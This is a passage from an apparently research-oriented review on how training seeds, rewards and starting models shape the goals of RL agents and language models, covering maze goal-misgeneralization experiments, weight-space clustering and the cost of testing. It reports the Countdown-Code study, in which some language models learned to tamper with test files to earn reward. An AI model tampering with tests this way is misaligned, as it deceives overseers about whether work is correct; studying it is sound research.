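Taking the order of the training stages into account improved the predictions surprisingly little. On held-out histories, the advantage over the model that ignores order is 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. The advantage is larger in the harder test. Order had a strong effect in the real agents mainly when the two goals shared a feature, and Brown and Young acknowledge that their equations may not yet capture this effect fully. These results bear on an objection to reasoning from priors and rewards alone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting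 AI motivations* points out that an agent that gets caught exploiting a loophole a few times early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would earn reward. If training often works like that, knowing which goals earn the most reward is of little use, and a tester has to follow training step by step. The mazes provide only weak evidence of such path dependence, but they involve at most two stages and a handful of features, so it had little opportunity to appear.

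Fitting values to each agent's own choices shows where the remaining error comes from. A separate value for every object and every agent gives a loss of 0.092, the lowest possible for any model with Boltzmann-rational choices. Requiring each object's value to be the sum of a colour value and a shape value raises the loss to 0.125. Predicting those values from training, without observing the agent, raises it to 0.151. Predicting the values from training therefore adds slightly less to the loss (0.026) than assuming that they are sums (0.033). This is a good result for a model with 57 parameters, since the fit with separate colour and shape values needs 2,980.

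The method is right in 88% of clear-cut cases when judged only by the favoured object, including episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Without those episodes, accuracy on the choice between the two objects is 79%, so part of the method's success comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything.

The additive values suit objects that consist of a colour and a shape, but a tester would need another way to describe goals that do not divide into separate features like these. The method also needs many trained and tested agents before it can make any predictions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that reflection can change the motivations of an AI that deliberates, but no simulation of reward and features includes this effect.

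Latent policy gradients are incomplete as a two-level model in one respect: they predict a single profile of values for each training history, so $p(g \mid R, \text{training})$ puts all its weight on one $g$. Brown and Young had only one agent per history, so they could not estimate how much values vary between runs. In the yellow-line example, a method like this would have to predict the same profile for red-trackers and green-trackers. The loss rises by 0.027 when the method predicts the agents' feature values from training, and that rise includes any effect of the seed on those values. Because the rise is small, large differences between seeds are probably not common in these mazes, though the average could hide rare ones. Completing the model would require training many agents on each history and fitting the spread of their values around the prediction.

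## Whether differences between same-reward agents are noise

Modelling how values vary between agents with the same training history is worthwhile only if that variation has some structure. Reward-level hypotheses treat it as noise, while under goal-level hypotheses, some of it may reflect different goals. Experimenters can test which description fits better by training many agents that differ only in their random seed.

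### What would count as noise

Suppose a tester trains 100 agents on one reward, gives each the same out-of-distribution test many times, and records how often each agent chooses object A over object B. If the differences between agents are noise, the scores should form one cluster around the average. Knowing that an agent chose A unusually often also should not help the tester predict its choices in a different test, between objects C and D.

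If the agents have different goals, their scores may instead form separate clusters, one for each goal. The agents should be competent whichever object they choose, because an agent that wanders at random also reaches A first about half the time. Their choices in one test should also predict their choices in another.

Clusters alone are weak evidence that agents have different goals, because they also appear when some runs learn a skill and others do not. Goals can differ without forming clusters, for example if agents in Monster Gridworld valued shields to many different degrees. Differences that carry over from one test to another are harder to explain as noise, although a habit such as following the left-hand wall could also produce them.

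Results are usually reported as averages over seeds with standard errors, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which hides these differences. If half of a group of agents choose A 30% of the time and the other half 70%, the group has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. A group of the same size with a single peak around 50% can have the same mean and standard deviation, and therefore the same standard error.

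### A thousand maze agents

For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 maze agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They built on a result from Langosco and colleagues, whose agents had learned to reach a yellow line. When those agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape.

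That comparison was flawed because the software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5 by 5 mazes without dead ends. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it hundreds of times.

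First they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. They then tested all the agents on the same 1,000 new levels, so differences between agents could not come from the choice of test levels. Over 1,000 levels, chance within the test gives an agent's score a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points.

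The researchers measured competence by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4, and an agent moving at random took about 96. They measured preference by recording how often the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent that wants only one object will sometimes step on the other along the way, so they also tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of episodes, and they therefore counted a score of 80% as a full preference.

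This baseline changes how to read the scores in between. If an agent heads for object A in a share $q$ of episodes, and for the other object in the rest, its expected score for A is

$$p = 0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1 - q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{p - 0.2}{0.6}.$$

A score of 65% then means the agent heads for A three quarters of the time. A score well above 80% suggests the agent actively avoids the other object.

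| Trained to reach | Background | Test | Result across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost competence |
| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split; many had no strong preference |
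| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |
| White line | Black | Yellow line or white gem | One competent agent in 512 strongly preferred the gem |

A general preference for colour does not easily explain the second row. The agents that had mostly chosen the gem over a red line often chose a green line over the same gem, and most remained competent in both tests.

### Seeing yellow through one channel

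Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain these results by noting that yellow combines red and green. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue, and nothing in training favours the red channel over the green one.

An agent that relies on the red channel barely notices a green line but easily sees a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel sees both and seems to choose the line, perhaps because its shape is familiar. So the same agent can seem to care about colour in one test and about shape in another.

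The textured backgrounds contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could explain why red and green lines gave such different results. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines against the gem became much more similar, as expected if the backgrounds caused the difference. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, but only the agents that preferred red lost some competence.

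The explanation also predicts that an agent's preference in one test will carry over to another. An agent that picks a green line over a red one is probably using the green channel, which shows a yellow gem but not a red line, so it should also prefer the gem to the red line in a separate test. A regression across the 100 agents confirmed this. An agent's preference between the two lines accounts for 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$, a correlation of about 0.75). If the differences were noise in the sense defined above, $R^2$ should be close to zero.

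The researchers had expected a closer fit. Sampling error cannot explain much of the remaining 44%. If preferences had a standard deviation of 20 points across agents, sampling would contribute less than 1% of the variance. Some of the rest may come from the method, because a straight line fits poorly when preferences level off at 20% and 80%, and some may come from differences in competence. But some may come from a second way in which the agents' goals differ. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. It seems to care about shape first and colour second, which no choice of channel alone would explain. The unexplained variance is therefore not necessarily noise, and more tests per agent could show how much of it also carries over.

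Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the target. They expected these agents to agree, but given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. They don't explain this split. Perhaps the agents differ in how they treat green light, which is present in the yellow line but not in the red gem. In related tests, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, and the researchers suggest that they may mistake green and blue lines for walls. An agent that made this mistake would avoid the yellow line, while one that ignored green would pursue it for its familiar shape.

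By the behavioural definition of a learned goal used here, an agent that reliably goes to green lines and one that reliably goes to red lines have different goals. The behaviour is also consistent with all the yellow-line agents having the same goal but recognising it differently, as two people might look for the same friend by hairstyle or by coat. Even under that interpretation, a tester needs to know which agent they have before they can predict what it will do.

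The many agents without a strong preference, which were often fully competent, are a problem for a simpler version of the goal-level view, in which every agent has one goal from a short list. A score near 50% could mean that an agent uses both channels or that it heads for whichever object is closer. The red-tracking and green-tracking agents in the earlier worked example are therefore the ends of a range with many agents in the middle, and a profile of values describes these agents better than a single label.

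Brown and Young trained their maze agents mainly on red and blue objects, which lack this ambiguity because each occupies one colour channel. This may partly explain why their predictions allowed for so little variation between seeds. But the red-line agents still split, so using a single channel does not guarantee that agents will agree.

### Rare agents

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so an agent has more ways to find the line. They gave each agent 11 tests and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

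Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent, so it meets the definition of having a different goal. Two others seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines, but it performed worse than random movement when both lines had a single pure colour, which is a failure of competence.

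A search through so many results will always find something odd. The researchers discount Agent-6406, which slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, because the differences were small enough to be chance. A strong preference over 1,000 levels, like Agent-439's, is not a sampling accident. How often such agents arise is much less certain, since one case in 512 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000. If the rate is 1 in 512, a set of 100 runs has an 82% chance of containing no such agent.

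### Clusters in language tasks

Networks that classify or produce text can show whether changing the seed leads to distinct solutions of one task, although they do not steer towards outcomes as maze agents do. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers that started from the same pretrained language model, BERT. The seed determined only the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer.

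In one task, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. It can often answer correctly by checking whether the two contain the same words, but this shortcut fails on a pair such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A diagnostic set of such pairs shows which classifiers rely on the shortcut.

The researchers then asked whether the different strategies correspond to different regions of weight space, the space of all possible settings of a network's weights. They took two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, mixed the weights in varying proportions, and measured the error, or loss $\mathcal{L}$, of each mixture on ordinary data. The height of the barrier between the networks is

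$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

If the barrier between two networks is near zero, every mixture of them works about as well as they do. A high barrier means that some mixtures work much worse. Barriers were low between classifiers that relied on the word-overlap shortcut and between classifiers that avoided it, but high between a classifier that relied on it and one that avoided it.

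Juneja and colleagues grouped the classifiers using a refined version of this measure, calculated only from ordinary data, and the groups still predicted performance on the diagnostic set. On another diagnostic test, classifiers that avoided the word-overlap shortcut tended to rely on a different one, treating a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. So neither strategy is simply a better-trained version of the other.

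Longer training did not merge the groups. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, classifiers near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of a group moved further in. The boundary is gradual, since classifiers close to it behave a little like their neighbours on the other side. The groups also differed in accuracy on ordinary data, so they were not perfectly matched in competence. The pattern may depend on the task, since most earlier studies of image classification had found that separate runs end up in a single valley once one allows for the arbitrary order of the neurons.

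Zhao and colleagues found an even sharper division when they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could get the training examples right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The two rules give different answers only on sentences with an additional clause, where a network that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100% and one that always moves the first scores 0%.

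The researchers trained 80 networks per setting. With three layers, the networks' scores formed one cluster around 70%, because the networks applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from a population of inconsistent networks or from one in which 70% of the networks follow the intended rule perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues checked the clusters with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak:

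$$D = \min_{F \text{ single-peaked}} \; \max_x \big|F_n(x) - F(x)\big|.$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of runs that score at most $x$, and $F$ ranges over all single-peaked distributions. The test rejected a single peak for the six-layer networks, even when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. This matters because a strict pass mark can split a smooth spread of scores into two groups. But the loss in ordinary language-model training had one smooth peak across 80 seeds, so a developer who monitored only that loss would not have seen that runs could differ in this way.

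Some of their clusters differ in competence rather than in anything resembling a goal. They also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, reset its last attention layer and output layer at random, and trained it further on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the 80 runs learned to answer in the required format, while others scored close to zero. This difference disappeared when a model three times the size was trained on the same mixture. With the grammar rules, however, it was the larger networks that split. Greater capacity made runs more alike in whether they could do the task, but not in how they did it when the training data supported two ways.

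### Runs that agree

In some experiments, the seed makes little difference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ran four learning algorithms 100 times each on a problem with only three states. Each algorithm reached a single policy in all 100 of its runs, but the four did not all reach the same one. The choice of algorithm therefore affected behaviour, while the seed had no visible effect. With no exceptions in 100 runs, the true rate of exceptions for each algorithm is probably below 3%.

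This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not always give agents different goals. But the agents trained in all three of the problem's states and the researchers examined their choices in the same three, so there was little room for their goals to differ. Wu and colleagues' tool-using transformers also varied little across seeds, and they too had little room to differ, because the candidate rules conflicted throughout training. In the experiments with yellow lines, ambiguous questions and word-overlap shortcuts, by contrast, most or all of the training examples fit more than one solution. Together, the experiments suggest that seeds can greatly affect the choices that training leaves open but have little effect on the others.

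Language models provide a more serious challenge, because separate runs grow more alike even though nobody has trained them to agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training they measured how similarly two models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, after a given text $s$:

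$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are models from different seeds. A higher value of conv means closer agreement.

Agreement between the models went through four phases. For about the first 16 training steps, all the models gave every token roughly the same probability. Up to about step 256, they quickly became more similar as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the context and moved apart again, although each was still getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly converged, and larger models converged faster. The smallest models hardly converged at all and ended about as far apart as they had begun.

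If the trend continues to much larger models, seeds might eventually make little difference to what a model predicts. But although the models converged on common tokens and on function words such as "the", they ended training further apart on rare tokens than they began. Differences between goals tend to appear in rare cases, which have little effect on an average over ordinary text. For example, suppose two models agree perfectly in 99% of contexts, and in the remaining 1% one assigns a probability of 0.9 to an option to which the other assigns 0.1. Their divergence is about 1.76 in those contexts but below 0.02 on average.

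Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases when the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so the pattern is not limited to raw prediction. They did not train the models by reinforcement learning or test them on choices between competing goals, so growing agreement about text may not extend to the goals such models would pursue after further training.

### Seeds and starting models

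Modern language models already know a great deal when reinforcement learning begins, and two models given the same reward may differ because of what they knew beforehand. Such differences are not same-reward spread as defined here, because the agents have not gone through the same procedure. In the two-level model, they are part of the "training" on which the probabilities of the goals depend. Testers can mistake the effect of a particular starting model for the effect of the random seed, or the reverse.

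Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the two by training two versions of the language model OLMo-2 7B on identical sets of stored answers to arithmetic problems, with identical rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after training on 5 billion tokens of more selective data. The rewards were assigned at random, so they contained no information about which answers were correct. They ran each combination of model version and answer set 16 times.

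| Answers written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers, which suggests that the starting model matters even when everything it learns from is the same. But in the second row, the best run accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average, so that comparison depends on one lucky run. The comparison in the last two rows is firmer, because the later version still gained about 11.7 points on average without its best run.

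Seeds made a large difference here too. When Mao and colleagues let the later version write its own answers during training, again with random rewards, four of eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% accuracy. Given the reported average gain of 26.8 points, the other four must have averaged no more than about 22%. Some of this spread is specific to random rewards, because each seed also produces a different series of rewards. The spread is also only in accuracy, so it shows that runs can diverge but not that the agents learned different goals.

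*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a difference in goals. In its task, a language model has to combine several numbers to reach a target, and it receives both the file for its solution and the file with the test that checks that solution. The training reward depends on whether the test passes and on correct formatting, so a model can earn it by solving the problem or by tampering with the files.

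Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on this reward. Two learned to tamper, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the experiment after first training the models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Several models that had not learned to tamper in the first experiment now did so during reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever did.

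Models with different starting points also tampered in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned from the contaminated examples, almost always rewrote the test so that it would accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without examples, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. The same reward had reinforced both strategies, so a reward-level prediction based on one model would have been wrong about the other.

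Khalifa and colleagues do not report repeated seeds, so some of the differences between the eight models could be luck. A second experiment makes luck a less likely explanation for the effect of the examples. They gave three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained tampering. Tampering developed most slowly at 5% in all three models, which would happen by chance once in 27 times if only seeds mattered. When they removed all tampering from the original examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly tampered during the same reinforcement learning. The evidence that earlier training matters is therefore fairly strong, but the differences between model families need more runs. To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the seed, an experimenter would have to train several starting models with several seeds each and compare the spread within a model to the spread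 between models.

### Frontier models

Nobody has published an experiment of this kind on a frontier model, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to repeat their study at that scale. The models in the experiments above have at most 8 billion parameters, and the clearest evidence for different goals comes from far smaller networks.

As a result, it is unknown how often two frontier models from the same training recipe would choose differently in situations the recipe did not cover, whether those choices would cluster, and whether a choice in one test would predict choices in others. The rate of rare outliers is even harder to establish, because an outlier that occurs in one run in 500 can be missed even among 100 maze agents. Developers could learn something by repeating only the reinforcement learning stage from a single pretrained model, but this would leave out any differences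 that arise in pretraining, and the experiments with OLMo-2 and Countdown-Code suggest those differences may be important.

Until someone measures this, a finding about one model's goal is established only for that model. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that such a finding may not hold after developers retrain the model with a different seed, even if they change nothing else. A developer who tests a model thoroughly and then releases a retrained version would need to repeat at least the tests that cover choices training leaves open.

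## What each kind of hypothesis costs to use

Testing a model again after retraining takes less work than finding out in advance what retraining could produce. A tester who bases reward-level predictions on trained agents has to find this out in advance, because the agents must show the range of behaviour that each candidate reward can lead to. Testing goal-level hypotheses takes far fewer agents, but someone has to supply the list of goals.

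### Candidates, seeds and test environments

Suppose a tester has $K$ candidate rewards, trains $n$ agents with different seeds on each, and runs every agent for $e$ episodes in each of $m$ test environments. If a training run costs $c_{\text{train}}$ and an episode costs $c_{\text{ep}}$, the total is

$$C = K\,n\,\big(c_{\text{train}} + m\,e\,c_{\text{ep}}\big).$$

Rewards that agree on every training level can share one batch of agents.

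Training can account for nearly all of this computation. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each of their first 100 maze agents for 10 million steps. A test on 1,000 levels, at about four steps each, adds only about 4,000 steps. But a wide enough set of tests can take as many steps as the training. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments, with 100 episodes of up to 200 steps in each environment. That comes to as many as 5.5 million steps per agent, compared with 3 million for a stage of training.

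Choosing tests carefully reduces $m$ and $e$ but not the number of training runs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an observer chooses the environments where an expert demonstrates a task. The method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It suits settings where a skilled person has to produce every demonstration, but a tester can get one from a trained agent by running it. For a reward-level tester, training the agents that supply the predictions usually takes the most compute.

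### How many runs it takes to see a rare goal

If a fraction $p$ of training runs end in a certain goal, one run misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once, this must fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. For small $p$ this is about $3/p$.

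A goal learned in one run in ten therefore takes 29 runs. A goal learned in 1 run in 512, as with the agent that preferred a white gem to a yellow line, takes 1,533. Each run took about 40 minutes of graphics-processor (GPU) time in the simplified maze and 40 hours in the original. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a data-centre GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At $2 an hour, the cost for each candidate reward is as follows.

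| Share of runs with the goal | Runs needed | Simplified maze | Original maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 19 GPU hours, $39 | 1,160 GPU hours, $2,320 |
| 1 in 512 | 1,533 | 1,022 GPU hours, $2,044 | 61,320 GPU hours, $122,640 |

On a single GPU, the last entry would take seven years. With ten candidate rewards it would take seventy.

These figures are closer to a minimum than to the number of runs typically needed. One odd agent could be an accident, and seeing a one-in-ten goal at least twice takes 46 runs. The rate of 1 in 512 is also uncertain. Its plausible range, from 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, corresponds to between 269 and about 60,000 runs.

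The formula also assumes that the tests reveal the goal whenever an agent has it. If one in ten agents has the goal and the tests reveal it in only half of those, the tester has to use $p = 0.05$ and train 59 agents. Training more agents will not help if no test separates the goal from the alternatives.

### Why nobody can do this for a frontier model

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. Training it 29 times would cost about $14 billion, and 1,533 times about $750 billion. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for the models it released.

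Repeating only the last stage of training would be cheaper. If that stage cost 1% of the whole, 29 repeats would cost about $142 million and 1,533 would cost about $7.5 billion. A large developer could afford 29 repeats, though they would miss differences that arise in pretraining.

Researchers who fine-tune existing language models also use few seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. It uses three. If one run in ten learns a particular goal, three runs have only a 27% chance of including it. For that chance to reach 95%, at least 63% of runs must learn the goal. The study also combines its seeds by majority vote, which makes sense for measuring a typical bias but would discard a goal that only one of the three models learned.

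Small models are an obvious substitute for large ones, but how much small models vary may be a poor guide to how much large ones do, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converge faster. Latent policy gradients take little compute to run, but fitting them requires hundreds of trained agents. Langosco and colleagues say that computing the probability of a run by training agents on every possible reward is intractable in practice, even for small networks.

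### One policy for each goal

A goal-level hypothesis applies however an agent acquired its goal, so the tester doesn't need to know how results vary across seeds, and one competent policy for each goal may be enough. The tester can find this policy by planning in a small environment, or by writing the goal as a reward function and training a network on it in a larger one. Training one network for each of ten goals in the simplified maze takes under seven GPU hours, whereas training 29 seeds for each of ten candidate rewards would take 193.

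One run is enough only if the network learns the goal the tester intended. If the tester trains a "reach the coin" policy on levels where the coin is always at the end, they will get another agent that runs past the coin. Adding a few levels with displaced coins may not prevent this, given what Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved about rare distinguishing levels.

Goal-level testers can get around this by training the comparison policy on the test levels, with coins in every position, because they want a policy that pursues coins there. Reward-level testers have to use the original training levels, because they are asking how agents trained on those levels behave elsewhere. Goal-level testers can also check the result by counting how often the policy reaches the coin.

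### Features that people would not list

Some methods reduce the list of goals to a list of features. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a state and action, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. The observer infers the weights from behaviour and so considers infinitely many goals at once, including mixtures. This would suit the Monster Gridworld agents, which valued shields to intermediate degrees. However, the method takes $\phi$ as known. If the only features are touching the coin and touching the end wall, no weights describe an agent that keeps moving right after it passes the wall.

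People tend to name the features they notice themselves. Few would have listed "bright in the red channel" for an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues found another example in a maze game where agents collect keys to open chests and receive reward only for the chests. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A tester might well list "collect keys", but would probably not think of "go to pictures of keys in the display".

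Some agents remain puzzling after the tests. One agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a red line slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and competently pursued the blue line over a green one. The researchers do not know why an agent would learn to seek blue while training to reach red. In mazes where both objects were invisible, some other agents took 38 steps on average to reach one of them, compared with 96 for random movement. Those agents may have learned a search routine, which a list of coloured objects as possible goals would not include.

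### Goals that depend on the situation

Even a complete list of objects can be too simple. The maze agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* goes sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, and the researchers asked whether its choice was predictable. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the square where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner, then fitted the formula

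$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}.$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the deciding square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the deciding square to the cheese.

The formula correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the three distances eliminates more than a third of that baseline's errors.

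The straight-line distance helped to predict the agent's choice even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent with fixed values for cheese and corner might prefer whichever takes fewer steps to reach, because a later reward counts for less. But walls block the straight line, so its length should make no difference to an efficient planner. The agent seems to respond to cheese that looks close, so a tester would need a hypothesis such as "cheese when it looks close, otherwise the corner".

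A natural way to shorten the list is to consider only the training-compatible goal set, but a tester who did so could not have described this agent, because that set excludes "reach the corner." In training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right, so an agent that went straight to the corner square would often have missed it.

### A policy and a critic that disagree

Inspecting the CoinRun agent's internals could have added the wrong goal to the list of hypotheses. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also mapped which parts of the image influenced the estimates, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

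A tester who treated the critic as a record of the agent's goal would therefore list the end wall as a goal, although the permeable-wall test showed that the policy does not stop there. This may be because training episodes ended at the coin beside the wall, so the policy never had to learn to stop.

Training on the coin reward produced both parts, so someone testing a reward-level hypothesis can make predictions about either part by training more agents and examining them, whereas a goal-level hypothesis covers only the policy.

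### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

An agent that runs past a coin may not want it, or may want it but fail to recognise it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this problem. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases. The pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.

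One might hope to exclude such pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be:

- The actor wants nothing, and its planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The actor gets a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does in each state and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
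- The actor gets a reward of −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof uses the fact that applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$. A program for any compatible pair therefore needs only a small addition to become a program for $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to $\pi$.

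An observer also cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the end and always chooses the worst plan. The two descriptions differ only by a pair of minus signs, so they are about equally simple. Testing in more environments does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

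To get any further, the observer has to assume something about the planner. The probability of a policy given a reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and behaviour cannot supply $P(p)$. The Boltzmann formula fills the gap by allowing a single planner, which favours better actions when $\beta$ is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human policies, but the arguments above apply to any policy. They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what counts as rational. This argument is less convincing for a maze agent, because "takes the shortest route to the corner" is a short description and may be as simple as the absurd pairs.

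The ambiguity between a goal and its opposite doesn't affect predictions of behaviour as long as the planner stays the same, because both goal-planner pairs predict the same actions in every level. It matters if the planner changes. If further training made the agent plan better without changing its goal, an agent that wants to reach the end of the level would reach it more often, while one that wants to avoid the end would start to stay away from it.

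### Learning several rewards from one data set

A tester can get help with the list from the training data. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a proprietary algorithm called ACE to derive two reward hypotheses instead of one. They wanted to repair a CoinRun agent, but the same hypotheses could also serve as candidate goals in a test. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train an agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which situations brought reward.
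2. Let it explore 50 levels with displaced coins and save the images from its first 50 steps in each, without any information about reward.
3. Use the labelled training data and the unlabelled images to produce two candidate reward functions. One of them rewarded getting to the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each candidate, and ask which one shows the intended goal.
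5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate.

The researchers then tested four agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Moves right at random, with or without jumping | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Trained on the candidate that the person chose | 71.7% |

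With this many levels, sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of levels does not explain the differences. However, the researchers do not report how much results vary across seeds, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe an open method for image classification, DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs. Each output has to fit the labelled data, and the network pays a penalty when its outputs carry information about one another on unlabelled data. Applied to two reward hypotheses, the quantity to minimise would be

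$$\mathcal{L}(R_1) + \mathcal{L}(R_2) + \lambda\, I(R_1; R_2),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the labelled data, $I$ is the mutual information between the two predictions on the unlabelled data, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

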